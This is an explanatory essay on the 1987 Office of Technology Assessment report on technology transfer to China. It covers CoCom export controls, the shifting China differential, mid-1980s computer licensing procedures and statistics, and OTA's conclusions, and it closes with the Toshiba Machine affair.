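# The 1987 report "Technology Transfer to China" and Cold War controls on computer exports

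## What was the 1987 report, and what controls did it examine?

*Technology Transfer to China* examines how far the United States should help the People's Republic of China acquire American technology, including computers and other goods with military uses. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, published the study in July 1987. Over the previous decade, China had turned to foreign suppliers to modernise its economy, and American governments had come to regard China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The export rules the study examined originated in an earlier period, when the United States and its allies treated China as an enemy.

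The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Banking Committee requested the study, and the Senate Intelligence Committee endorsed the request. They wanted to know the economic and strategic implications of technology transfer to China, and what Congress could do to affect it. OTA began with energy technology, releasing a memorandum in September 1985 that members of Congress used in their debate on a nuclear cooperation agreement with China.

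Alan T. Crane directed the project, and Martha Caldwell Harris handled US policy and the allied controls. The staff surveyed companies, visited China and commissioned background papers from contractors, one of whom assessed anti-submarine warfare technology. In July 1986 they held a two-day workshop on China's future with academics, think-tank analysts and officials from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Much of the commercial evidence came from firms that wanted to sell to China, and executives from McDonnell Douglas and Wang Laboratories sat on the advisory panel. For export controls, OTA had the Commerce Department's licensing data, which was better evidence than exporters' complaints. An Assistant Secretary of Commerce gave the researchers access after formally finding that it was in the national interest.

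OTA defined technology transfer as a government, company or institution providing the information China needs to improve its ability to design or produce goods or services. This may or may not involve selling a machine. IBM, for example, had sold many computers to China but transferred little beyond training in their use, while Wang was negotiating a joint venture to assemble and eventually manufacture microcomputers there. Export controls covered both machines and know-how.

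The controls worked through licences. As Nimmo (1984) explains in *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China*, an American exporter could ship less sensitive goods under a general licence, a standing permission that required no application. Other goods needed a validated licence, which authorised a specific export. The hard cases were dual-use technologies, goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses. Computers were the main such technology, making up about 80 per cent of the value of the licences that the United States approved for China in 1986.

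### CoCom and its lists

Most American security controls on civilian goods carried out decisions the United States had made with its allies in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. An earlier OTA study describes CoCom in the chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). American, British and French officials conceived it in talks after the Second World War. They settled its framework in November 1949 and it began operating on 1 January 1950, so histories give either year as its founding. The Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and Italy were also members from the start. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. By 1987 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

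CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement. Its members met secretly in Paris and made decisions unanimously, but those decisions were not legally binding. American aid helped hold the arrangement together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States could threaten to cut off aid to a country that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did so. European and Japanese officials told OTA in the late 1970s that they still found CoCom useful, although they complained about American delays and about how much the lists covered.

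There were three lists: munitions, atomic energy, and an industrial list for dual-use goods. The industrial list caused far more argument than the other two. Members would sell goods on its strictest part to communist countries only if all members agreed to an exception for that sale. The National Academy of Sciences set out the tests for listing in *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987). An item qualified if it was specially designed or principally used for weapons, if it contained unique know-how that could significantly and directly help weapons development, or if the target countries lacked it and were unlikely to fill the gap within a reasonable time.

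Computers were strong candidates for control under the tests of know-how and deficiency. CoCom first controlled them in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a history based on Japanese, American, Chinese, British and French sources. At a CoCom meeting in late 1968, American delegates argued that computers could improve the yield and efficiency of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. The British delegate replied that computers were now used throughout civilian life, from geological prospecting to the census. Both descriptions were accurate, so a flat ban was hard to defend and unrestricted trade alarmed the Pentagon.

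As a result, the system relied largely on exceptions. From 1973 to 1977 computers accounted for half or more of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved. Members rarely refused requests, and when they did, the objection nearly always came from the United States. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet the United States also submitted about two-fifths of that year's requests. American firms led the world in computers, so the embargo affected them more often than their competitors.

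### A differential that changed direction

The phrase "China differential" refers to any difference between how CoCom treated China and how it treated the Soviet Union. The phrase can mislead because CoCom's controls were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union until the 1970s, but looser from 1980.

During the Korean War, the allies created a China Committee, ChinCom, to administer restrictions on trade with China and North Korea that were tighter than those on the Soviet Union. European governments gradually reduced these restrictions during the 1950s, and the allies ended the differential between China and the Soviet Union in 1957. The dates in the literature vary because ChinCom continued to exist after its special list was abolished. Nimmo dates the list's abolition to 1957 and Gong to 1958, but members did not formally dissolve the committee until January 1972, on a Japanese proposal.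 The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971. It also restricted some 1,100 items that communist countries could freely buy from its allies and other suppliers.

CoCom members then brought the differential back. They simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but withheld the easier procedure from China to hinder its nuclear weapons testing. Gong dates this revision to 1968 in some places and 1969 in others, apparently because members negotiated it in 1968 and introduced it in 1969. OTA's 1979 account of CoCom does not mention this episode and treats the differential as having ended in 1957, probably because of CoCom's secrecy.

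The new restriction had weak support. Japan had told the State Department in October 1968 that it would not accept tighter controls on computers for China, and Britain wanted markets for its heavily subsidised computer industry. In March 1972 the State Department observed that the differential hurt the United States more than its allies in avionics, communications equipment and computers, because the embargo blocked the more sophisticated American products but allowed less advanced foreign ones. President Nixon accepted the State Department's advice to abolish the differential, despite the Defense Department's resistance, and in March 1974 he ended the difference between American restrictions on computer exports to China and to the Soviet Union. CoCom moved more slowly. By March 1975 its members had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only the computer.

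### Two computers, 1975–76

Export controls formally treated China and the Soviet Union equally, but American officials still decided which computers China could have. Gong reconstructs two applications that had different outcomes even though the computers were similarly sophisticated.

In February 1975 the American firm Burroughs planned to sell a B-7700 computer to the China National Machinery Import and Export Corporation, a state trading company. Burroughs argued that the machine was no more powerful than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. The State Department objected, and that September the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the Secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense, rejected the application because it considered the computer too sophisticated. Part of the difficulty was that the intended uses ranged from hydraulic engineering to metallurgy, and a general-purpose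 machine with many users is easy to divert to military work. American officials therefore wanted strict on-site checks to confirm that the computer was being used as declared, but the Chinese would not accept them. When Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, complained to President Ford in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger replied that US policy barred both China and the Soviet Union from receiving computers capable of ten million operations per second.

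The Cyber 172 came from the French subsidiary of another American company, Control Data. In February 1974 the subsidiary and a French geophysical company offered China the computer with software for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration. Control Data's Canadian subsidiary led a rival bid. The French side won a contract worth $6.7 million after six months of talks. The sale needed American permission as well as CoCom's, and in May 1975 the French subsidiary applied for a US licence through its parent company.

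This time the American government neither approved nor refused the sale. It asked the CIA to assess the Chinese computer industry, and the agency reported in October 1975 that Chinese computers were only about as effective as American ones from ten years earlier. That finding could support either approval or refusal, because China had a civilian need for the computer but also stood to gain more by diverting it to military use. France, which wanted Chinese oil as well as the sale, began pressing for a decision in September 1975. American officials had to weigh a quarrel with an ally against a military risk that was fairly small given the computer's declared purpose.

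The negotiators then worked on the safeguards. The Chinese trading company at first declined to identify the computer's users and uses. The State Department agreed to accept a letter containing most of this information instead of a formal end-user statement, and dropped some of the stricter procedures it required of Soviet buyers. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set a condition restricting use of the machine at the seismic data centre for at least three years, which the Chinese were certain to reject. To get around this condition, Control Data proposed in May that a technical service agreement take the place of inspection. The company would station one of its employees at the site for eighteen months, with the possibility of later visits. The Chinese agreed in principle, though not to unrestricted access.

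The Commerce Department approved the licence on 20 October 1976, and the American delegate at CoCom withdrew the US objection. Control Data did not deliver the computer until September 1979. It was larger and more capable than any a Western company had previously sold to China.

Gong explains the two outcomes mainly by end use, and even writes that the Cyber's narrow purpose made on-site safeguards unnecessary. The months of bargaining over a resident technician suggest otherwise. The Americans could accept a light safeguard because the computer had a single declared use, and the Chinese could accept it because it took a commercial form. French pressure kept the application under consideration during the negotiations. Timing may also have helped, since approval came about a month after Mao Zedong's death and American officials described it as a gesture of support for the new leadership. Two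 cases are too few to show which of these factors was decisive, but they do show that a machine's speed did not alone determine the outcome. They also show that in 1976 the United States was already making concessions to China that it denied to the Soviet Union, despite its official policy of even-handedness.

### The tilt toward China

President Carter kept that policy when he took office in 1977. It changed in 1979, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and the United States and China established full diplomatic ties. In February the State Department invited allies to discuss sensitive sales to China privately at the highest political level, and to avoid debating any special arrangement in CoCom. In August Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls in several areas of advanced technology. The Defense Department then revised its guidelines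 so that officials could treat Chinese applications differently from Soviet ones. Historians call the new policy the "China tilt".

Some allies objected to favouring China. West German officials feared that it might break CoCom apart, since they thought the organisation was viable only if it treated all communist countries alike. French officials thought special treatment would make a mockery of the security interests that CoCom existed to protect. These objections carried less weight after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States put a formal proposal to CoCom in March 1980, and within weeks the members broadly accepted preferential treatment for China. At the same time, they stopped granting the Soviet Union exceptions to the general embargo.

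American regulations then changed in steps. The Commerce Department sorted countries into lettered groups according to how strictly it controlled exports to them. Nimmo traces China's moves between these groups, which reflected its changing status.

| Period | China's country group | Other countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Until the embargo ended in 1971 | Z | Cuba, North Korea, North Vietnam |
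| From shortly after the embargo to April 1980 | Y | Warsaw Pact countries |
| April 1980 to November 1983 | P | None |
| From November 1983 | V | Western Europe, Japan, India and many others |

While China was in group P, the Reagan administration adopted what officials called the "two times" rule. From 1981, they would look favourably on exports to China at twice the technological level they permitted for the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the rule's meaning "remained less than clear". An engineer could check whether one computer was twice as fast as another, but many of the goods on the control list had no single measure to double.

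The administration announced China's move to group V in mid-1983 and put it into its regulations that November. The change was less sweeping than it sounded, since China became the only country in the group whose purchases remained subject to CoCom and national security review. The new rules still went well beyond the bargain over the Cyber 172. They allowed officials to approve a licence even where the Chinese user was military, but called for extended review or denial of exports that would contribute directly and significantly to fields such as nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare and intelligence gathering. They also introduced a "green zone" of goods that the Commerce Department could normally approve by itself.

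These were American rules, and CoCom could still hold up a sale that the Commerce Department was willing to license. In December 1985, CoCom's members agreed that each government could approve exports to China without asking the others first, for equipment below set technical limits in 27 categories, including computers. Exports of more powerful computers still needed every member's consent. Some accounts date the change to early 1986, when it took effect in American licensing. The number of American applications for exports to China pending before CoCom fell from 287 in January 1986 to 187 in April 1987.

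## How did a computer get licensed for China in the mid-1980s?

An American company that wanted to sell a computer to China in 1986 started with entry 1565 of the Commodity Control List, the Commerce Department's catalogue of controlled goods. CoCom's industrial list used the same number for computers. The controls covered memory, disk and tape storage, and links to remote terminals, but officials sorted computers chiefly by processing data rate, a measure of speed in millions of bits per second.

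### How the rules measured speed

The processing data rate depended on how quickly a computer carried out its instructions and on how many bits each instruction and number contained. Hong Kong, a British territory that applied the allied controls, printed the definition in its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988). The main formula was:

rate = (0.85A + 0.15B + 0.40C + 0.15D) ÷ (0.85E + 0.09F + 0.06G)

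A and B are the lengths, in bits, of a fixed-point and a floating-point instruction. C and D are the lengths of the numbers those instructions operate on. E, F and G are the times, in microseconds, that the computer needs for a fixed-point addition, a floating-point addition and a floating-point multiplication. Fixed-point arithmetic suits whole numbers, while scientists rely on floating-point arithmetic because it can be used with very large and very small numbers.

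For example, a computer might use 32-bit instructions and numbers and take one microsecond for a fixed-point addition, two for a floating-point addition and four for a floating-point multiplication. For this computer, the formula divides 49.6 bits by 1.27 microseconds, which gives a rate of about 39 million bits per second. The regulations also defined a fixed-point rate, and the computer's official rate was the higher of the two.

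The formula gave most weight to simple addition. Doubling the speed of all this computer's floating-point arithmetic would raise the result by only about a fifth, even though weapons designers depend on such arithmetic. American officials later moved to a measure based on floating-point calculation, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

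Under the rules, when several processors shared a main memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others counted at three-quarters of its rate. Three processors each rated at 40 million bits per second would count as 100 million. Processors without a shared memory counted separately.

The limits rose as computers improved. In 1974 President Nixon raised the ceiling for simplified review of sales to communist countries from 8 to 32 million bits per second. His directive is in a declassified CIA file, *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for computers below 2 million bits per second with very small memories. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* (Lachica, 1985) lists the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80 among the models companies could now export freely.

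*Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) described how CoCom treated faster computers bound for the Soviet bloc. Each government could license computers rated between 5 and 15 million bits per second on its own if it reported the shipments monthly. For computers rated between 28 and 48 million, the other members had 30 days to review the sale and were supposed to favour it if the buyer was suitable. At 48 million or more, every member had to agree. The computer in the example above, rated at 39 million, would have gone through the 30-day review.

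A low rate alone did not guarantee that a computer could be exported freely. When Mann's magazine asked whether machines rated between 5 and 15 million now could be, William Archey, the acting assistant secretary of commerce in charge of licensing, said it depended on the model: "Is it ruggedized? Does it have a hard disk?" A ruggedised computer is one built to survive rough conditions. The new rules distinguished three grades of ruggedised computer, but clearly defined only the military grade. Another Commerce official complained that the rules now relied on definitions "in words, not in numbers".

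### Green, intermediate and red zones

The Commerce Department published separate limits for exports to China in the Federal Register on 27 December 1985. Goods within these limits were in the "green zone", where Commerce could normally decide on license applications alone. The zone first covered goods in seven categories of the control list, then grew to 27 categories in early 1986 and later to 30, although only the less advanced goods in each category qualified.

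The rules were vague for goods above the green zone. Earlier controls had also defined an intermediate zone and a red zone of goods that officials would probably refuse to license. By 1987 the published rules no longer defined a red zone, and nothing above the green zone was strictly forbidden. Officials decided each case separately, guided by the military fields, or "mission areas", that the 1983 rules had singled out.

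Computers were hard to judge by that standard, as a contractor's study for the Office of Technology Assessment shows. The contractor sorted the critical technologies of anti-submarine warfare by how easily governments could control them. Some, such as sonar domes and the algorithms for classifying targets, were easy to control because they were not on the commercial market. Others, including spectrum analysers and local computer networks, were more complicated to control because simpler versions were on sale. The contractor considered controls on minicomputers and fast mathematical processors "futile" because they were so widely available. Refusing to sell a navy an ordinary computer therefore achieved little, even though it needed computers to hunt submarines. Officials had to look instead at the buyer, the stated use and what else the buyer could get.

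### Two applications

A company with an order for small computers inside the green zone applied to the Commerce Department for an individual validated licence. Commerce had ten days to do an initial screening, then gave the application to one of four teams, each responsible for a group of products. One team handled both microcomputers and telecommunications equipment, and another handled larger computer systems. A special China team had handled these applications for part of 1985, but Commerce abolished it in a reorganisation that November.

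If the computers were within the limits and the paperwork was complete, Commerce could issue the licence without consulting anyone else. The law gave it 60 days, but a decision usually took a few weeks. The 1985 changes also let CoCom members themselves license the re-export of American green-zone goods to China, so companies that sold through Europe or Japan no longer needed a second licence from Washington.

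An application for a more powerful computer began the same way, but after screening, Commerce passed it to other agencies as a "referred case." Depending on the computer and its buyer, these could include the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. At the Pentagon, it went to the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviewed the most sensitive exports. By law, the agencies had 120 days from receipt to decide the case or send it to CoCom.

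Many referred cases went through the State Department to CoCom, where the other members reviewed them. That stage alone took 81 days on average in the first quarter of 1987. The statutory limit for applications that went to CoCom was 160 days in all, and Commerce officials told OTA that such cases normally exceeded it.

The agencies sometimes disagreed. Lee (1985), in *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*, describes how disputes were handled under the export law of 1969. A disputed application went to an Operating Committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and then to a more senior committee. If that committee was not unanimous, the case went to assistant secretaries or to the Export Administration Review Board, the cabinet-level body that had turned down the Burroughs computer in 1975. A new law in 1979 gave the Defense Department a formal right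 to take its objections to the President.

By the mid-1980s, the Operating Committee formally reviewed only a handful of cases, and cabinet-level reviews were unusual. If the agencies disagreed about an application and nothing forced a decision, it could wait for years.

Approval of a powerful computer usually came with conditions. American officials had let companies lease such machines to China for seismic work, for example, and they could also require monitoring of the site or limit which Chinese staff had access. Control Data had negotiated over much the same conditions in 1976.

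### What the licensing data show

OTA used Commerce Department records to measure how the system performed. Licences approved for China in 1980 were worth $374 million, more than 60 per cent of it for equipment to make semiconductors. In 1985 the total was almost fifteen times as large, and most of it was for computers.

| Year | All licences approved for China | Computing equipment | Computing share |
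|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $2,004 million | $1,164 million | 58% |
| 1985 | $5,493 million | $3,897 million | 71% |
| 1986 | $3,366 million | $2,694 million | 80% |

The value of approved licences overstates what China received. In 1985 approved licences were worth $5,493 million, but all American exports to China that year, including farm products and other goods that needed no such licence, came to $3,855 million. The 2,688 used licences that exporters returned to Commerce in 1986 had authorised $761 million of goods, of which the companies had shipped $483 million.

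Some of the difference arose because a company might receive a licence in one year and ship in the next, or need one just to take a machine to China for a demonstration. But demonstrations and re-exports together accounted for less than $100 million in 1986. OTA thought that in many cases the sale never happened, because the buyer lost interest while waiting or because several American companies had obtained licences to compete for the same order. Chinese buyers were also short of foreign currency. The table is therefore a better guide to what Washington was willing to allow than to how many computers reached China.

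Refusals were rare, as the outcomes of completed applications show.

| Completed applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 1985 | 70.4% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| All countries, January 1985 | 83.1% | 0.6% | 17.2% |
| China, December 1986 | 89.3% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| All countries, December 1986 | 93.9% | 0.4% | 5.7% |

The denial rate for China rose tenfold, but the monthly number of denials rose only from about one to about five. The change in applications returned without a decision mattered more. Licensing officers could return an application if they needed more information, and critics suspected that they used this to refuse sales without saying so. In January 1985 they returned almost three in ten applications for China. By the end of 1986 the share had fallen to fewer than one in ten, as Commerce began to work with exporters to supply the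 missing information.

Delay was the larger problem. The average time to complete a China application rose from 83 days in January 1985 to 94 that June, fell to 60 a year later, climbed back to 77 by December 1986, and then dropped to 57 in April 1987. Referred cases took far longer than the average, at more than 200 days in December 1986. Since they made up about 30 per cent of completed cases in that quarter, the rest must have taken about three weeks.

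The larger green zone did little to reduce referrals in its first year. Commerce decided 70 per cent of completed China cases by itself in both the first quarter of 1985 and the last quarter of 1986, and 78 per cent in early 1987. One likely reason the share didn't rise sooner is that companies applied to sell more advanced products once the simpler ones had become routine. The agencies did get better at meeting their deadlines. The share of completed referred cases that ran past the legal limit fell from 70 per cent in early 1985 to about 30 per cent by late 1986.

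Averages of completed cases leave out pending applications, which OTA counted separately. In December 1986, about 1,300 applications for China were pending, and 524 of them had passed the statutory limit. All but 63 of the late applications were referred cases. The following month, 809 applications, worth a total of $806 million, were more than 60 days old. Of these, 207 were for computers, and 134 of the 809 were more than a year old.

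Some of these companies had asked Commerce to hold their applications, and 97 had already received letters warning that the government was leaning towards refusal. One company had submitted more than 15 per cent of the delayed applications.

The queue at CoCom shortened and then grew again. American applications for China pending there fell from 267 in January 1986 to 116 that December, but by April 1987 there were 187. (The summary of OTA's report gives 287 for the first of these months, but only 267 fits the 57 per cent fall that OTA calculated for the year.)

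### Why difficult cases stalled

Exporters blamed the Defense Department for most delays, but records of where applications were held, and for how long, could not show which department was responsible. In January 1987 most of the old applications were at Commerce, and those at the Pentagon made up only about 5 per cent of the value of these applications. The Pentagon also took only 25 days on average over China cases in the last quarter of 1986. But it could return a case promptly with a recommendation to refuse or a request for more information, and the time spent resolving these issues then counted as Commerce's.

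Commerce was formally in charge, but the Pentagon was better organised for these arguments. Commerce had lost some of its best young staff to industry and the Pentagon, and had not filled all its vacancies. Exporters also complained that the two departments read the same rules differently. They told OTA that the Pentagon had at first approved 16-bit microcomputers for China, then refused them, then approved them again. Defense officials said this was inaccurate and that any refusals had nothing to do with the level of technology. OTA did not establish which side was right, but it found that the departments disagreed on some important policy questions.

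Commerce and Defense officials disagreed about whether a red zone still existed. Commerce officials said that it did in practice. Defense officials denied it and said that they considered every case above the green zone on its merits. Two years earlier, the departments had taken nearly opposite positions on sales to the Soviet bloc. Mann reported that the Pentagon called 48 million bits per second a "red line", while Commerce officials insisted that CoCom had rejected any such line, although they accepted that the threshold had a similar effect. Neither department, then, took the same position on fixed limits in both cases. A fixed limit for the Soviet bloc would have stopped sales that the Pentagon opposed. For China, where the government's general policy was to approve more sales, case-by-case review may have given the Pentagon more influence than a published limit would have.

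There were also reasons to leave the red zone undefined. China might have taken offence at a public list of what it could not buy, and officials would have had to revise the list whenever technology or relations changed. But this discretion made licensing harder for exporters, who could not look up what the government had previously approved above the green zone. They had to learn from officials, or apply repeatedly and see what happened.

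Large companies tested the limits of the controls by applying for licences. Applying took time but no money, and there was no penalty for leaving a licence unused. A successful application also gave them evidence to cite in the next one. Small firms could seldom spare the effort, and consultants in Washington built a business handling applications for them. This testing of limits helps to explain both the backlog and the surplus of unused licences.

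An approval did not always determine how officials would decide the next case. When the White House authorised the Control Data sale in October 1976, it stated in a memorandum, preserved in the CIA file, that the exception set no precedent for China or other communist countries. A decade later, officials and exporters were still arguing over whether a conditional approval set a precedent. The agencies also kept separate databases, which made it harder to decide cases consistently. For example, the State Department handled applications from other CoCom members but had no ready access to information about American applications for similar equipment.

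### How the allies licensed

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, other CoCom governments could generally decide on even sophisticated dual-use exports within a few weeks, while the United States often took months and sometimes years. The United States also controlled some goods that were not on CoCom's lists, and it alone required companies in allied countries to get its permission before re-exporting American products. Allied governments regarded this as interference in their affairs.

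American officials had some grounds for the re-export rule. A Commerce Department review from the mid-1970s, part of which is also in the CIA file, examined 51 suspected violations of American export law. Nearly 80 per cent involved illegal activity in Western Europe, and most concerned electronic equipment. The review attributed the violations partly to weaker enforcement by the allies. But its evidence concerned smuggling and predated the looser controls on China of the 1980s.

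American companies often complained to OTA in the 1980s that allied governments were deliberately approving sales to China that CoCom's rules did not allow. OTA could not substantiate this with any specific example from China. Companies in every country seemed to suspect their competitors of evading the rules, and some foreign exporters accused the United States of doing so for its own commercial benefit, by relaxing its China policy before CoCom had agreed to the change.

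The lack of proof does not show that the allies were strict, because CoCom's proceedings were secret and a company that lost an order could rarely see the licence its rival had obtained. Archey told Mann that the United States had recently shown other members that some of their customers in the Soviet bloc were military, which suggests that allied checks sometimes missed military buyers. But governments could also reach different decisions without breaking any rule, because CoCom's members had room to interpret the limits for China. Some also pushed harder than Washington for exceptions. In late 1986 the Baltimore *Sun* reported that Britain was to sell China advanced fibre-optic telecommunications equipment of a kind that American firms could not export, a sale to which the United States had agreed.

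## What did the report conclude, and were its judgements borne out?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that the United States could sell China more dual-use technology without much military risk, at least for some years. It judged that even the worst case involved "only moderate direct risk to the United States". Four American administrations had already backed closer relations with China, and OTA did not propose changing that policy. It wanted faster and clearer licensing, with controls concentrated on fewer goods.

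### Why OTA thought more sales were safe

OTA began by conceding that China's armed forces could probably obtain any civilian technology the country imported. All six ministries that made weapons also made civilian goods, and a defence commission reviewed requests for expensive foreign technology. China was also pushing its military factories to make civilian goods, which would make it even harder for a foreign supplier to keep its products from the military.

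However, access to technology was of limited use without assimilation, the ability to use, reproduce and improve it. OTA's main example was the Spey, a British jet engine. Britain had transferred the technology for making it, but the Chinese factory never began serial production. China also lacked the clean rooms and test equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits, and its factories could not make metals pure enough for advanced airframes. Some imported computers stood idle for lack of expertise or adequate electricity. Successful reverse engineering, taking a product apart to learn how to make it, was rare.

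Advanced weapons also depend on many technologies. To destroy a submarine, a navy has to detect it, identify it, track it, come within range and attack, and poor equipment at any stage can make the operation fail. Some of the technologies in the contractor's study were sold openly, but China had so many gaps to fill that a single import would rarely give it a new capability. OTA contrasted this with the Soviet Union, whose industry was advanced enough that one foreign technology might fill a critical gap.

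OTA concluded that exports could safely increase, but that the risk would grow as Chinese industry improved. It also warned that many routine sales might together produce a sudden improvement in one military field, even if no one in Washington had decided to provide that help. It therefore recommended periodic assessments of the sales' combined effect.

The argument is more convincing for know-how than for finished machines. Most of the evidence on assimilation concerned manufacturing, and a factory that cannot build a jet engine gains little from the drawings. But a computer can be useful to people who could never build one. For finished machines, OTA had to argue that a weapon needs many other components, which China would eventually acquire.

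### Spectrum analysers and supercomputers

OTA tested its reasoning on the spectrum analyser, which separates a signal into its component frequencies. Manufacturers use it to study vibration in machinery, and navies can use it to identify a submarine by its sound. For sonar, the instrument must process sound as fast as it arrives. An analyser qualified for the green zone if it took at least 50 milliseconds to calculate 512 frequency lines. Without losing data, such an instrument could follow a range of frequencies no wider than about 10,000 cycles per second, or 10 kilohertz (512 divided by 0.05 seconds).

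Hewlett-Packard's model 3561A took about 170 milliseconds per calculation, or only 3 kilohertz. This put it well inside the green zone, but the Commerce Department had recently been treating applications for it as though it fell outside. The faster 3562A calculated 2,048 lines in 50 milliseconds, or about 41 kilohertz, and needed a fuller review. Commerce had obtained approval for analysers that calculated 512 lines in as little as 4 milliseconds, which OTA regarded as the practical limit.

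One possible change was to relax the limit on the instruments' speed from 50 milliseconds to 20. American submarines were too quiet for this to endanger them, and China would have found the instruments extremely hard to copy. A better Chinese system might also force the Soviet Navy to replace its older submarines off the Chinese coast. But Taiwan had older submarines too, and they would be more vulnerable if China attacked. The decision therefore depended partly on how much weight to give Taiwan's safety, which technical measurements could not settle. OTA estimated that looser limits might add only a few hundred thousand dollars to annual sales.

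Supercomputers were the main exception to OTA's relaxed view, because they could help China process satellite images, analyse underwater sound and design nuclear weapons. China had built a supercomputer called the Galaxy, which was much less powerful than the American Cray-2 but showed that Chinese specialists could put an advanced machine to use. They would still have had to write their own weapons software, which OTA expected to be inferior to American programs for many years.

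OTA didn't rule out selling China a supercomputer, perhaps for weather forecasting, a purpose for which the United States had authorised a sale to India. As safeguards, American technicians could stay with the computer around the clock and do all repairs, and the supplier could leave out any remote connection. OTA acknowledged that no safeguard was perfect. It also noted that Japan made comparable machines, and that engineers would eventually be able to combine smaller computers to do a supercomputer's work.

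### Five approaches to China

OTA identified five themes in the American debate. The dominant one was flexible liberalisation, under which officials gradually loosened controls and judged the more sensitive exports case by case. This approach had let officials adjust policy as relations improved, but it left technical licensing staff making what were in effect policy decisions.

Supporters of active cooperation wanted the government to promote technology transfer, perhaps through an aid programme and more export finance. OTA pointed out that the United States would then have to keep its markets open to the resulting Chinese goods, and that it might regret the policy if China's leaders turned back to the Soviet Union.

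Others wanted to use access to technology as leverage over China. China had recently joined the International Atomic Energy Agency and accepted its safeguards while negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which suggested that bargaining could work. But OTA thought bargaining would succeed only in a few important cases, negotiated privately. Officials could hardly attach political conditions to each of several thousand export licences, and China could often buy the technology elsewhere.

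Advocates of caution saw China as a potential adversary with an unpredictable political system, which might use American technology against Taiwan or other neighbours. Some also feared that it would become a formidable commercial rival. OTA took the uncertainty seriously, but thought that new restrictions would alienate China without keeping advanced technology from it. It also believed that the hope of modernisation had encouraged China to behave more constructively abroad, and that economic failure could make it more dangerous. OTA wrote that if relations turned hostile, "the present system can adapt to the change."

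That last reply matters most, because the others depend on predictions about Chinese politics. If the government could restore controls quickly, it could tolerate misjudging China's intentions. But it could not take back machines already sold or knowledge Chinese engineers had already gained, so even a quick response would only limit China's later gains.

The remaining theme was a multilateral approach, in which the United States, Japan and Western Europe would coordinate their controls and export finance. This addressed the problem of other suppliers, but such agreements tend to be only as strict as the most permissive member will accept. Asian countries outside CoCom were also beginning to produce and trade in advanced technology.

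### What Congress could do

Many of OTA's options were meant to make officials reach decisions. Congress could let the Commerce Department approve a disputed application unless the Defense Department formally appealed to the President. It could also make approval automatic after six months unless the Secretary of Commerce explained the delay in writing. OTA accepted that automatic approval might lead to some bad decisions. It suggested a target of six days for simple green-zone cases.

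Another option was to define a red zone for use only within the government, which would help licensing staff more than exporters. OTA also proposed five-year plans for particular industries, so officials could raise the green zone's limits before a backlog made this necessary.

The United States could also drop its unilateral controls if it failed to persuade its allies to adopt them within a reasonable time. A bolder step was to remove China from CoCom review altogether. OTA thought that this would signal full acceptance of China as a trading partner, and that the main commercial benefit would come from faster decisions in Washington. But it expected CoCom's members to hesitate, because restoring the review would be "awkward" if China's policies changed.

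The National Academy of Sciences reached similar conclusions about American controls in general. The publisher's summary of the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) describes the control system as "both necessary and appropriate". A draft described that January in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* recommended ending the Pentagon's "de facto veto" and bringing American controls into line with those of the NATO allies. The Academy wanted the National Security Council to do more to settle disputes between departments, but OTA preferred to strengthen the Commerce Department because the council's effectiveness depended on how much interest its staff took.

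The economist William Finan estimated for the Academy that the direct effects of export controls in 1985 were a $9.3 billion cost to the American economy and the loss of 188,000 jobs. He put the total cost, including wider effects, at $17.1 billion. The estimate included paperwork and lost sales to both Western and communist countries, but left out items such as sales of foreign products that contained American components. It is of little use for judging the effect of controls on trade with China, which bought only $3.9 billion of American goods in total that year.

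Richard Perle, the Assistant Secretary of Defense who had championed strict controls, dismissed the draft as the work of "largely interested parties". The panel did include executives of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but its chairman, Lew Allen, was a former Air Force chief of staff, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA. The panel agreed unanimously on the main findings, according to the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*.

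The Pentagon estimated that without controls the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the resulting advances. The Los Angeles Times reported that the panel doubted these figures and that the Pentagon would not supply the supporting data. The two sides' totals were similar, so they could not show whether the controls were worth their cost. The case against controls that only the United States imposed was stronger, because buyers could avoid them by going to another country. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traced American industry's concern almost entirely to such unilateral policies.

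### The Toshiba affair

A scandal was already raising doubts about the allied controls when OTA published its report. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, had supplied the control units. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had obtained export approval by describing them as simpler models that CoCom did not restrict. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale told CoCom about it in December 1985, but the case became a public scandal only in 1987.

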